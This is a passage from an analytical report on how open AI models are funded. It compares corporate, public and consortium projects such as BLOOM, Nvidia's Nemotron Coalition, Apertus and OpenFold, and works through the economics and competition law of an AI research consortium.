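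This was only a partial return to openness. A few days earlier, Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, so it was already behind Meta's closed models when it came out. It was still the strongest American open model by a wide margin, though weaker than the best Chinese ones.

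Meta switched to closed models shortly before it began to charge for access. Once it was charging, giving away its best model would have reduced its sales, as it always would have for OpenAI. Giving away an older model loses fewer sales because customers who will pay for the best have moved to newer ones. Meta may also have worried about misuse, so the timing alone doesn't prove that money was the reason.

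Alibaba has similarly offered its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud, according to Interconnected, while other Qwen models remain free to download. The website BestHub lists Qwen 3.6-Plus among the closed versions. The free models bring developers to Qwen, and those who want the best version have to become Alibaba's customers. If the free models fell too far behind the closed ones, developers could move to another lab's open models.

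OpenAI also now offers both open and closed models, after years of keeping its leading language models closed. It released the gpt-oss models openly in August 2025 but still sells its flagships only as a service. OpenAI set no revenue limit for gpt-oss, so other cloud companies can host those models without paying it. It loses little by this as long as customers will pay more for its closed models.

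## What have joint AI model projects produced?

Groups of organisations have built several useful open AI models together, but their language models have seldom matched the best single-company models for long. In the largest current project, Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, one sponsor appears to pay for most of the work.

### BLOOM and its volunteers

BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, began in 2021 as a year-long research workshop. Hugging Face organised it and supplied many of the full-time staff. Volunteers from universities and companies formed working groups on topics such as data, model design and licensing. French public research bodies gave the project computing time worth about €3 million on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. Engineers from Nvidia and Microsoft helped adapt their companies' free training software.

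BigScience released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, in July 2022. It was about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3 and could write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone could download it under a licence that banned certain harmful uses, so the volunteers who built it had no advantage over other users. In English, BLOOM was about as good as the original GPT-3 from 2020 but worse than newer models. "LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models", the February 2023 paper that introduced Meta's first Llama models, said that neither BLOOM nor any other open model could compete with the best from Google and DeepMind.

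In small tests before the main training run, BigScience's members found that multilingual models did clearly worse in English than models trained only on English. They still chose to cover many languages because they wanted a model for people whose languages other developers had neglected.

BLOOM's timing was also unlucky. Its designers followed the usual rule of the time, which favoured very large models trained on fairly little text. Less than three weeks after the main training run began in March 2022, DeepMind published evidence that labs should use about 20 tokens of text per parameter, compared with about two for BLOOM.

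BLOOM trained on 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. Under DeepMind's rule, BigScience would have done better to use the same computing to train a model with about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. But it had prepared only about 340 billion tokens of text, so it couldn't simply switch to the smaller model. The team extended BLOOM's run by 25 billion tokens, reusing some of the text.

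Companies made the same mistake. Meta's OPT, released two months before BLOOM, had a similar number of parameters and was trained on even less text. But Meta could pay for another attempt, whereas BigScience had a one-off grant and volunteers with other jobs. Hugging Face organised a narrower successor project with the software company ServiceNow. StarCoder, the project's 2023 programming model, had less than a tenth of BLOOM's parameters and matched an early OpenAI coding model.

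BLOOM's data stayed useful longer than the model did. Four years later, Nvidia included BigScience's dataset in the training text for its largest Nemotron 3 model, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

### Who is in the Nemotron Coalition?

Nvidia (2026) launched the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March with eight AI companies as its first members. They are to help build an open model, which Nvidia will train on its own cloud service and use as the basis for its Nemotron 4 family. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that building a leading model is "a major investment most organizations can't make alone".

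| Member | Main business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Language models | Building the first base model with Nvidia |
| Black Forest Labs | Image and video models | Expertise in models that handle images |
| Cursor | An AI programming tool | Test data and requirements from real programming work |
| LangChain | Software for AI agents | Software for running the models as agents, and tests of how well they do |
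| Perplexity | AI search | Experience of developing models |
| Reflection AI | Open models | Work on making open models dependable |
| Sarvam | AI for Indian languages | Expertise in speech and local languages |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Tools for adapting models | Collaboration on data |

Four more companies joined in June: H Company, Naver Cloud, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. Their contributions will include data, tests and training environments, according to Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents*. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a company's software, where a model practises tasks and a computer marks the results. Several cybersecurity partners have joined since.

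These contributions address Lambert's complaint that improvements have no route back into a released model. Cursor can see where models fail in real programming work, which Nvidia would find hard to learn from its own tests. If Cursor turns those failures into test data, Nvidia can work on them before releasing the next model, and every other user benefits too.

Membership doesn't seem to commit a company to much. At the launch, Nvidia wrote only that members "may contribute" data, tests, research and experts, and it announced no fee or minimum contribution. Members still build their own products, and several of them compete. Mistral and Reflection, for example, both sell open models to businesses and governments. They can share a base model and compete on what they build on top of it, but each has a reason to keep its best data for its own version. Companies in Japanese consortia similarly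 ran private projects alongside the joint ones.

### Who decides, and who pays?

Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, describes the coalition as a series of separate projects. According to the AI newsletter Turing Post, each project has its own partners, goals and licence, and an agreed list of what each partner will provide. In the first project, Mistral and Nvidia alone are pretraining the base model. More members will take part in post-training, when each can shape the model for its own uses.

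This arrangement avoids one of Lambert's worries, a large committee trying to direct a single training run. Two companies with experience of large models can settle the design, and work can start without, for example, Sarvam and Cursor agreeing on programming data. But most members have little formal say. Turing Post sees no sign of democratic governance and describes the coalition as open in what it produces but centralised in how it works. Nvidia owns the cloud service and the Nemotron name, so members would struggle to overrule it.

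Nvidia also appears to pay for nearly all of the computing, including experiments and data generation, which Catanzaro puts at about two-thirds or more of the total. Mistral may be doing some of the early work on its own machines, though neither company has published a breakdown.

By a rough calculation, the members could be paying for only a small part of the model. If the twelve companies that had joined by June each lent five engineers for a year, at $300,000 per engineer, they would spend $18 million. That is less than 4 per cent of the total if the model costs $500 million. This share isn't a fair measure of how much the members help, because their data could be worth much more to Nvidia than it cost them to collect. But it is small enough that a member could leave without putting the budget at risk.

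The coalition therefore looks more like Olson's group with one large member than Lambert's consortium of companies that shared the costs. Nvidia stands to gain enough to pay alone, because it expects to sell more chips and learns from its own models what future chips will need. The other members aren't necessarily free-riding, since a start-up may not have $40 million for a joint model.

For the same reason, the coalition is weak evidence about whether companies would share the cost of a leading model in cash. Lending staff and handing over data is easier when somebody else pays for the computing. The companies may also want the publicity. Turing Post suggests that Reflection and Thinking Machines, which had released little by March, gained standing from being listed beside Nvidia, and that Nvidia gained from their founders' reputations.

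### What has the coalition released?

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026 and credited coalition members with contributing to it. Their contributions were probably small, since the model came out about three months after the coalition began and its technical report lists Nvidia as the only author. The release is better evidence of what Nvidia can do as a sponsor than of what the coalition can do together.

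Nemotron 3 Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which would take about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.5 times as many as GLM-4.5 took. In Nvidia's tests, it was roughly as accurate as GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5, each made by a single Chinese company, but produced text faster. It was 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen 3.5.

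Those speeds come from a comparison that favoured Nvidia. Nvidia ran all the models on its own recent chips, but it used its own serving software for Nemotron and vLLM for the others, so some of the difference may be due to the software. Competitors also soon released newer models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Mozilla reports that it scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for one of the leading closed models.

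Nvidia published the training recipe, new training data and reinforcement learning environments along with the weights. According to Turing Post, it had released 25 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 21 of these environments with the Nemotron 3 family by March. Other developers can therefore reuse much of this work without joining the coalition.

The report on Nemotron 3 Ultra also contains results that could save other labs some experiments. Nvidia did most of the training arithmetic with four-bit numbers, which is faster than using the usual 16 bits but less precise. To measure the loss in quality, it copied the model at three points during training and trained each copy on another 74 billion tokens with 16-bit numbers. On average, the model's prediction error differed by less than 0.4 per cent. The three tests used 222 billion tokens, about 1 per cent as many as the main run. When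 the main run later became unstable, Nvidia found that 16-bit numbers didn't fix the problem, so another lab in the same position would know to try other fixes.

However, only labs with Nvidia's recent chips can make full use of the method, because it uses Nvidia's own four-bit format. Research that a company publishes for free can therefore benefit its own customers most.

Nvidia also used Alibaba's free Qwen models to generate practice questions, including many about law. Alibaba isn't a member of the coalition and had no part in the work. In a test on a smaller Nemotron model, adding the new legal datasets raised the average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. Informal pooling of this kind may so far have helped Nvidia's models at least as much as formal pooling through the coalition, although nobody has measured what the members added.

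The model the coalition set out to build isn't available yet. In August, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the largest version would have at least a trillion parameters. Final training wasn't finished, but some employees thought the model could be ready by late autumn.

On 1 December, Nvidia announced that Nemotron 4 Super would be the first model released in the new family, in early 2027. In the previous generation, "Super" was the middle size, with 120 billion parameters. Nvidia credits coalition members with supplying data and expertise, and promises that the model will generate text five times as fast, with the highest efficiency in its class. Outsiders can't check these claims until the release. They can then compare the model with those that Nvidia's rivals have built alone, but it will still be difficult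 to separate the effect of the members' help from that of Nvidia's new design. Nvidia could do so by training a small version without the members' data and publishing the difference, as it did for its legal datasets.

### Public models in Switzerland and the European Union

Two Swiss technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the public model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Taxpayers fund all three institutions, and researchers at those institutions made the decisions. Anyone can use the weights, the training code and the methods for rebuilding the training data, including commercially.

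The larger model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 16 times as many as BLOOM used and almost as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra used. Public institutions can therefore pay for a substantial training run when they have a national supercomputer. The Swiss one, Alps, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and the team used up to 4,096 of them at a time.

Apertus did well for a fully open model, particularly in less common languages, but it was weaker at mathematics and programming than the best open-weight models of the time. This was partly because its developers had other aims. They left out text from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it, even where older collections already contained it. They also used a design in which every parameter works on every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model such as Nemotron 3 Ultra can have almost eight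 times as many parameters for about the same training computation.

Charles University in Prague leads OpenEuroLLM's 20 institutions, which include universities, companies and supercomputing centres. The project's three-year budget is €37.4 million, of which the European Union's Digital Europe programme provides €20.6 million. Split evenly, the full budget would give each institution about €620,000 a year, enough for a handful of researchers.

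OpenEuroLLM's 10 million GPU-hours come on top of its budget. At $2 an hour they would be worth about $20 million, although some of the European machines have older chips that would be cheaper to rent. The Allen Institute used slightly fewer GPU-hours for Olmo 3. OpenEuroLLM has a harder task, because it aims to cover all the official EU languages and several others, and its computing time is spread over four machines with different chips.

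By the summer of 2025, OpenEuroLLM and a related European project had released small test models for 38 languages. Each has about 2 billion parameters, and researchers can use them to compare training data across languages. Like the SNP map, they are a shared research tool rather than a product. OpenEuroLLM started in February 2025 and has until early 2028 to finish its main models. By then, private developers will probably have replaced their models several times.

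Apertus probably gained from having fewer partners. Its two universities and computing centre could share one machine and one plan, while OpenEuroLLM has to divide a modest budget among 20 institutions in different countries. But two projects aren't enough to show that small groups do better, especially since these two started with different machines and aims.

### Money promised and money spent

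Other projects have raised or requested large sums but have produced less so far. Current AI, a non-profit that wants to create a free public alternative to commercial AI, began at a summit in Paris in early 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that the French government gave it an initial €100 million. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce have also promised money. None of them expects a financial return.

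By July 2026, these commitments had passed $400 million, about 16 per cent of the $2.5 billion that Current AI hopes to raise over five years, but it had only just started to spend the money. Even the full amount would average $500 million a year, so Current AI would need four years to pay for a single $2 billion model of the kind Lambert imagines.

Current AI may do better to fund work that companies neglect. Stanciuc gives the example of a farmer in India who wants to identify a plant disease but speaks a language that existing models handle badly. Speech recordings and tests in that language would cost far less than a leading model, and every developer could use them. A commercial lab has little reason to pay for them if the farmers can't afford its service.

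Project Tapestry is at an earlier stage. It belongs to the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded in 2023 and which now has more than 200 member organisations. The alliance wants researchers, data owners and countries with their own AI programmes to build a common open foundation. In its 2026 campaign, it set targets of more than $100 million in funding and 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing for all of its open-source work, not just Tapestry.

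Ten thousand GPU-years are about 88 million GPU-hours, more than ten times what the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. If donors provided that much computing time on suitable machines, the alliance could support a serious model. But it was still looking for model builders and computing partners, who can apply by signing a letter of intent, which usually doesn't commit anyone to pay.

The alliance charges some companies for membership of its new trade association, but those fees go towards lobbying, publicity and industry programmes. The highest-paying members get a seat on a committee that steers policy. Joining Tapestry is a separate process, so a company could pay the top fee without funding any research on a model. The fee might still be worth paying, since a law against open models would hurt all of these projects, but it doesn't pool development costs.

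### OpenFold's copy of AlphaFold 3

The OpenFold Consortium has a much clearer target than the general-purpose projects. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into part of that shape. In 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with drugs, DNA and other molecules. Academics and non-profits can run the model, but drug companies can't use it commercially, and nobody outside the two companies has the training code (Drug Discovery Online, 2025).

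The OpenFold consortium and Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University are developing a version of AlphaFold 3 that companies can use. They aim to reproduce AlphaFold 3 exactly, according to the OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview* (2025). The consortium's members include drug companies, software companies and academic groups. Members have provided money, computing and scientific expertise, according to SynBioBeta's *OpenFold Consortium Unveils Preview OpenFold3*. A non-profit foundation hosts the project, and an executive committee with members from industry helps to run it.

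The OpenFold Consortium published a preview of its model in October 2025. Novo Nordisk, one of its executive members, hopes the model will help it choose better drug targets and design molecules faster. Cyrus Biotechnology plans to use it to design enzymes for treating autoimmune disease. As with the SNP map, these companies can share the model and still compete in selling medicines.

In March 2026, the OpenFold Consortium released an improved version of OpenFold3 with its training data, code and tests. It reported that the model was competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most types of molecule. The main exception was antibodies and the targets they bind to, which are important in drug development because many modern medicines are antibodies. The consortium has made improving in this area a priority for 2026. Since the reported results come from the consortium's own tests, companies would be wise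 to try the model on unpublished structures before relying on it.

Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, an open alternative to AlphaFold 3 with similar accuracy, in November 2024, almost a year before OpenFold's preview. Boltz-1 also allowed commercial use. A small team with one plan was faster than the consortium in this case, as Lambert would expect. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, followed Boltz-1 with a model called Protenix. The consortium says OpenFold3 now does well against earlier open models.

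Consortium members may still get benefits that a quick release by one laboratory doesn't guarantee. OpenFold has promised long-term maintenance, which matters to a company that builds its research around the model. Members can also influence what the consortium develops next, so a drug company that needs better antibody predictions could reasonably pay for that work even if its competitors will be able to use the result.

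The consortium accepts companies, universities and non-profits. When it announced the March release, it invited new partners to help pay for computing, data and engineers, but did not mention its fees or any early access for members. Everyone could download that release on the same terms, so a company that had paid nothing got the same files as Novo Nordisk.

Some drug companies also train OpenFold3 on their confidential structures through the AI Structural Biology Network, which works with OpenFold. Each company's data stays on its own machines and only changes to the model's weights leave them, so the companies don't see each other's structures. Participants get a version trained on all their data, while outsiders can count only on the public model. This gives companies a reason to take part that a fully open release can't offer, and the public model remains free.

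OpenFold and Apertus have each given outsiders a finished model and the means to study how it works. The Nemotron Coalition has much more computing power but has not yet released its main model.

| Project | Who pays | Who decides | Output | Do outsiders get the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | French public bodies and Hugging Face; volunteers gave time | Working groups, with Hugging Face coordinating | A 176-billion-parameter model in 2022 | Yes |
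| Nemotron Coalition | Apparently mostly Nvidia | Nvidia, with different partners for each project | Some help with Nemotron 3 Ultra; Nemotron 4 Super due in early 2027 | The same models, but no say in their design |
| Apertus | Swiss taxpayers | Two universities and a computing centre | Two fully open models in 2025 | Yes |
| OpenEuroLLM | The EU and other public funders | 20 institutions, led from Prague | Small test models; main models due by early 2028 | Yes |
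| Project Tapestry | Still seeking partners | The AI Alliance and future partners | At the recruiting stage | Planned |
| Current AI | France, foundations and companies | The non-profit | Over $400 million promised; spending began in 2026 | Planned |
| OpenFold | Member companies and other supporters | An executive committee and a Columbia laboratory | OpenFold3, with its data and code | Yes, except for versions trained on private data |

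## How could a consortium keep its members contributing?

In April 2026, Lambert predicted in Interconnects that companies will eventually have to fund leading open models together, because rising costs and the money to be made from closed models will deter any one company from funding them alone. Lambert expects many companies to keep releasing small models that customers can adapt, but few to keep releasing large ones. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai would come under financial pressure first. Nvidia could continue longer, but it might stop if its models competed with its biggest customers, if those customers began making their own chips, or if it decided to keep its best model for itself.

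Companies that rely on open models would then have a reason to share the cost, but Lambert still worries that a committee of funders would interfere with the single team that training needs. Lambert also has an interest in the matter. According to Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, Lambert now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit that does open research into frontier AI and might benefit from new funding like this.

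Events since April support only part of the forecast. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, and Wall Street analysts expect this to hurt the company, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rival companies* (2026). Lambert thinks the money Huang directed to open models will "very likely dry up". But on 1 December Nvidia was still promising a new Nemotron model. On the same day, Amazon surprised almost everyone by releasing Ergo, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. If a new sponsor appears whenever an old one leaves, companies can put off paying for a consortium.

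Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, doubts that money is the main problem. In an interview that Lambert quotes and agrees with, Patel says most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest are spread across a hundred start-ups. If he is right, a consortium that only collected fees would struggle to find people who could spend them well, and it might do more good by bringing some of the scattered researchers together.

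### When is membership worth the fee?

A firm that can download the finished model anyway shouldn't count the model's whole value as a reason to join. It should count only what it gets by paying: early access, influence over the design, and any effect its payment has on whether the consortium finishes the model or how good the model is. Joining makes sense if

early access + influence + effect of the payment ≥ dues

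where each term is the value to that firm.

Suppose a firm's dues are $40 million, one-fiftieth of the cost of a $2 billion model. If six months' early access is worth $5 million a month to the firm and influence is worth $8 million, the two benefits total $38 million. The firm would stay out unless its payment also changed the result in a way worth at least $2 million to it.

Firms have the least reason to join a consortium that looks sure to succeed. If the model is worth $100 million to a firm and the consortium is short of money, the firm's payment only has to raise the chance of success by two percentage points to be worthwhile. But if other members have already covered a $2 billion budget, the payment makes the budget just 2 per cent bigger. To justify the payment, the model would have to become 2 per cent more valuable to the firm, which is unlikely because extra computing brings smaller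 and smaller gains.

Longer early access would persuade the firm to join, but everyone else would have to wait longer. The table assumes that outsiders together lose $60 million for each month of delay.

| Early access | Worth of access and influence to the firm | Effect its payment must have | Cost of the wait to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 million | $32 million | None |
| 3 months | $23 million | $17 million | $180 million |
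| 6 months | $38 million | $2 million | $360 million |
| 7 months | $43 million | None | $420 million |

With a seventh month, the firm joins regardless of how much it thinks it would affect the project. The consortium gains $40 million in dues, and outsiders lose another $60 million. If ten firms are hesitating, the trade-off looks better, because the same month would bring in $400 million, which could pay for a much better model.

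Early access is also worth less than it seems because the field moves so fast. If another lab released an equally good free model after three months, the firm's six months of early access would be worth $15 million instead of $30 million. By Lambert's measure in December, American open-weight models had usually been eight or nine months behind the best closed ones, and Ergo was about six months behind. A model that was six months behind when the consortium finished it would be about a year behind when outsiders got it.

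If members used their early access to build open-source tools, as Lambert suggests, outsiders would at least get working software along with the model. Members could start building these tools during training, using unfinished versions of the model, so the consortium might not need to hold back the final version for long.

As a consortium grows, each member pays lower dues but also has less influence. Suppose that getting the model in the right size is worth $80 million to a member firm. In a group of ten, the firm's vote might raise the chance of that by ten percentage points, worth $8 million. In a group of fifty, the vote might add only two points, worth $1.6 million.

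### Minimum dues and conditional pledges

Minimum dues stop companies from joining for a token payment, which Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition appears to allow. But they can also exclude small firms that would have contributed, as SEMATECH's minimum fee did with small chipmakers. Suppose 20 large firms would each pay up to $45 million and 30 smaller ones up to $15 million. A uniform fee of $40 million would raise $800 million from the large firms and nothing from the smaller ones. A fee of $15 million would bring in all 50 firms but raise only $750 million.

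Offering two levels of membership, one at each fee, would raise $1.25 billion. But the higher level has to offer the large firms at least $25 million in extra benefits, or they will choose the cheaper level. The consortium would probably have to give the large firms longer early access or more votes, and the smaller firms may object to both.

A conditional pledge binds a firm only if enough others make the same pledge. In the earlier game with ten developers, each gained $30 million from a model that cost $100 million. If each is asked to pledge $10 million on the condition that all ten sign, a firm that refuses gets no model, so it can't free-ride. A firm that signs gains a net $20 million if the others sign too, and loses nothing if they don't.

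The other nine may not abandon the project as they pledged, because they could still build the model for about $11.1 million each and gain almost $19 million each. A firm that expects them to do this will refuse to sign. The pledge works only if the nine can't easily make a new deal, for instance because they would miss the deadline for reserving chips.

Requiring everyone's signature also becomes impractical in a large group. If each of fifty firms independently has a 95 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is about 8 per cent. If the project needs only 45 signatures, the chance of getting enough rises to 96 per cent, but up to five firms can then stay out and get the model for free.

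In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) proposed a way to make signing more attractive. The organiser promises to pay each signer a small bonus if the project falls short of its target. With a bonus of $1 million and a target of ten out of ten, a developer does better by signing, whatever the others do. It gets $20 million if they all sign and $1 million if another developer refuses, while refusing gets it nothing. The organiser pays nothing if the plan works, but could owe $9 million if one firm refuses. It also has to guess what the model is worth to each firm, because a single developer that values it at only $8 million would make the plan fail.

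### Paying with chips or staff

Companies reluctant to pay cash may be willing to lend computing time or engineers, but they then have a reason to overvalue what they give. For example, a cloud company could contribute ten million GPU-hours at its list price of $4 an hour and claim to have paid $40 million. If each hour costs the company $1.50, it has spent $15 million, and if the consortium could rent similar chips for $2 an hour, the contribution is worth $20 million. Crediting the company at the market price would be fairer.

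Governments have had the same trouble with research subsidies. Katz and Ordover cite a study of a 1981 American tax credit for research. After the credit was introduced, companies' research spending rose much more on their tax forms than it did in a business magazine's survey. Some companies had probably relabelled ordinary work as research.

Donated chips may also come at awkward times or in small, separate clusters. Such clusters are hard to use for one large training run but good enough for experiments and data generation. Staff are more valuable than chips if Patel is right about the shortage of talent, but companies have an incentive to keep their best researchers and lend the ones they can spare. The lead lab could insist on interviewing them. Members could benefit from lending good engineers, who would bring the experience of training a large model back to their employers.

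### Giving more to those who contribute more

A consortium could also base each member's reward on its contribution. Researchers have studied this in federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together while each keeps its data on its own machines. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) show that if everyone receives the same model, most participants may stop collecting data and rely on those who can collect it most cheaply. They propose giving each participant a model whose accuracy depends on how much data that participant contributed. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) similarly add noise to give smaller contributors weaker models.

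Suppose a member can supply up to ten datasets, each of which costs $2 million to prepare. If it receives the full model regardless of what it contributes, and each dataset makes that model worth only $500,000 more to the member, it supplies none. If each dataset instead entitles it to a better version of the model, worth an extra $3 million to the member, it supplies all ten and gains a net $10 million.

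Publishing the full model removes this incentive, because a member with a weak version can download the good one. An open consortium would have to vary the date of access rather than the quality of the model. If early access is worth $5 million a month, two more weeks of it are worth about $2.5 million, which is still enough to pay for a dataset. A member that contributed ten datasets would earn about five months of early access, so outsiders would have to wait too. A consortium could also keep some versions private for contributors, as the drug companies working with OpenFold do.

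The consortium also has to measure each member's contribution. A common method is the Shapley value, which is the average improvement from adding a member's data to every possible combination of the other members' data. With ten members, that takes more than a thousand training runs. The consortium could use small models for these runs, but data that helps a small model may not help a large one. If two members supply the same documents, either copy adds almost nothing once the other is included, even though the model may need one of them. Members could also tailor their data to score well on the tests.

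### Promises from buyers and governments

Many companies would like a strong open model to exist, even if they don't want to help build one. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) reports that AI bills are rising, customers are wary of depending on one or two suppliers, and investors are increasingly interested in a single American open model as good as the Chinese ones. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive has told investors that customers want a good open model and worry about relying on China.

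A consortium could raise money from this demand by asking companies to commit in advance to buying hosting from it. If 100 companies each promised to spend $10 million a year for two years and a fifth of that went to research, the consortium would have $400 million to develop the model. A lab might be able to borrow against such promises before it had anything to sell.

But once the weights are public, another host could leave out the research charge and sell the same service for 20 per cent less. Every committed buyer would then be paying $2 million a year for research that others got for free. Buyers also don't know how good the model will be, so they would want the right to withdraw if it turned out badly, and that would make lenders nervous.

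The consortium could use a licence that requires the cheaper hosts to share their revenue, as Moonshot has done with Kimi K3 and Amazon now does with Ergo. It isn't clear that such licences raise much money, and Lambert would like to know whether they work for the labs that have tried them. Florian Brand, who discusses open models with Lambert on the *Interconnects* podcast, doubts that Amazon will earn enough from Ergo to justify the legal work for itself and its customers.

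Matching public funds increase the amount a member's payment adds to the budget. If the government adds a dollar for every dollar of dues, a $40 million payment adds $80 million, so the payment is more likely to pass the joining test. This works only if the public money depends on the dues. If a government has already decided to pay for the model, or the matching fund has run out, a firm can stay out without reducing the project's public funding.

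### One lead lab or a committee?

Fifty companies will not agree on one model. A phone maker may want a model small enough to run on its devices, while a software company wants the best possible model for programming and a bank cares most about reliability with long documents. The members could vote on a few large decisions and leave the rest to a single lab.

Under existing research contracts, companies often outsource the work and split the cost equally. Majewski's *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?* examined the contracts of 142 American research ventures, which averaged about seven companies each. Almost half paid somebody else to do most of the research. Of the 128 ventures with enough detail to classify, the largest group, 56, outsourced the work, and all but one of these split the cost equally. Only three of the 142 created a jointly owned company with shares.

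Close competitors were especially likely to outsource. For an average venture, a typical increase in rivalry among members raised the chance of outsourcing from 47 to almost 72 per cent. Majewski links this to Katz's theory, since hiring an outsider stops rivals from holding back on research that would help them all equally. An open model is similar because everyone gets the same files. The theory therefore supports having many firms pay for one focused team, which would also address Lambert's objection.

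However, software ventures, the most common kind in the sample, were about 27 percentage points less likely to outsource than otherwise similar ones. Perhaps software is easier to divide into parts that each company can write itself, which would make it a poor guide to training a model. Majewski had contracts for only 15 per cent of the ventures registered with the government, all from before about 2004, and the contracts don't show which ventures succeeded.

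The drawback of outsourcing is that members don't learn much from each other. Majewski doubts that it has any benefit beyond sharing costs and avoiding duplicate work. Only 19 of the 128 ventures let researchers move between companies, and rivals and large groups were less likely to allow it. But five of the 56 outsourced projects allowed it, which suggests that a lead lab could take in members' engineers without handing control to a committee.

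Public funding can discourage consortia from outsourcing their research. Ventures linked to the federal standards institute, whose Advanced Technology Program paid part of the cost of companies' joint research, were about 30 percentage points less likely to outsource. If a government required every member to take part in the research, it could end up funding the committee that Lambert fears.

The members' contract with the lab could fix the budget, model sizes, languages to be covered, release date and licence. The lab would choose the design and the mix of training data. The members need to supervise the lab, because it will learn more from the work than anyone else and could use that knowledge in its own closed product. Regularly publishing the lab's code, logs and intermediate versions of the model would reduce this advantage and make it easier for the members to hire another lab.

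### Leaving the consortium, and who owns the results

Members do the most damage to a project when they leave halfway through. If fifty companies each promise $20 million a year for two years and ten leave after the first, the other forty must each pay $25 million to keep the annual budget at $1 billion. If that increase drives out ten more, the remaining thirty must each pay about $33 million.

The consortium could keep members from leaving early by collecting all the money at the start or requiring a year's notice. But strict rules may put companies off joining, particularly when they don't yet trust the lab. A reasonable compromise would let members leave only if the lab missed a target everyone had agreed on beforehand, much as the SNP Consortium's members could leave only if the project underperformed. Under this rule, members of the AI consortium could not leave just because a rival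 had released a good free model, which is when they would most want to.

The members would also need to agree to an irrevocable open licence before training starts. In about a third of the contracts Majewski examined, each member could stop its partners from licensing the joint research results to outsiders. Majewski thinks firms wanted to keep their own technology from reaching competitors through a partner. In an open model project, such a veto would let a single member block the release after everyone had paid.

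Members also need permission to use each other's existing inventions. In 36 per cent of the ventures, partners licensed these to each other for the research. Majewski is unsure whether they did this to learn from each other or just to avoid being sued.

Data is harder to handle than patents, because a lab can't easily remove a company's documents from a model once it has trained on them. A member might let the lab train on its data on the condition that the lab doesn't publish it or show it to other members. The model then wouldn't be fully open, even if its weights were released, so the consortium would have to choose between better data and a fuller release. Designs like FlexOlmo, in which a contributor can withdraw its part of the model, would give members more control, but nobody has tried them at the size of a leading model.

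### What does competition law allow?

American companies rarely formed research consortia before 1984, partly because they feared that the government or their competitors would take them to court. Judges treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They assess others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires judges to apply the rule of reason to joint research.

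Companies get more protection if they register their venture by sending the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a list of members and a statement of purpose. A registered venture that loses a competition case owes damages equal to the other side's losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993, and 942 ventures had registered by the time of Majewski's study.

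Katz and Ordover point out that the law doesn't cover partners' exchanges of information about costs, sales, prices or marketing unless the research reasonably requires them. It also generally doesn't cover agreements that limit members' other research. Members of an AI consortium could safely share the results of training experiments, but they should not discuss what they plan to charge customers for running the model.

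The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors on 11 December 2024 (Cadwalader 2026), leaving American companies with less official advice. According to the legal site Mondaq, the agencies considered the guidelines out of date but issued no replacement, and told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions. The guidelines had included what the law firm Pillsbury describes as "antitrust safety zones". One of these protected most joint research if at least three other independent groups were able and willing to do something similar. An open model consortium might have qualified easily, since so many labs train large models.

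The Justice Department (2026) asked for comments on new guidance by 24 April. The agencies were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The 1984 and 1993 laws still apply. A consortium can ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

A European Union regulation that took effect in July 2023 exempts joint research from the general ban on agreements that restrict competition. Members that compete with each other qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25 per cent when they sign. A consortium of the largest cloud companies could exceed that. It could still be legal, but its members would have to show that its benefits outweighed any harm.

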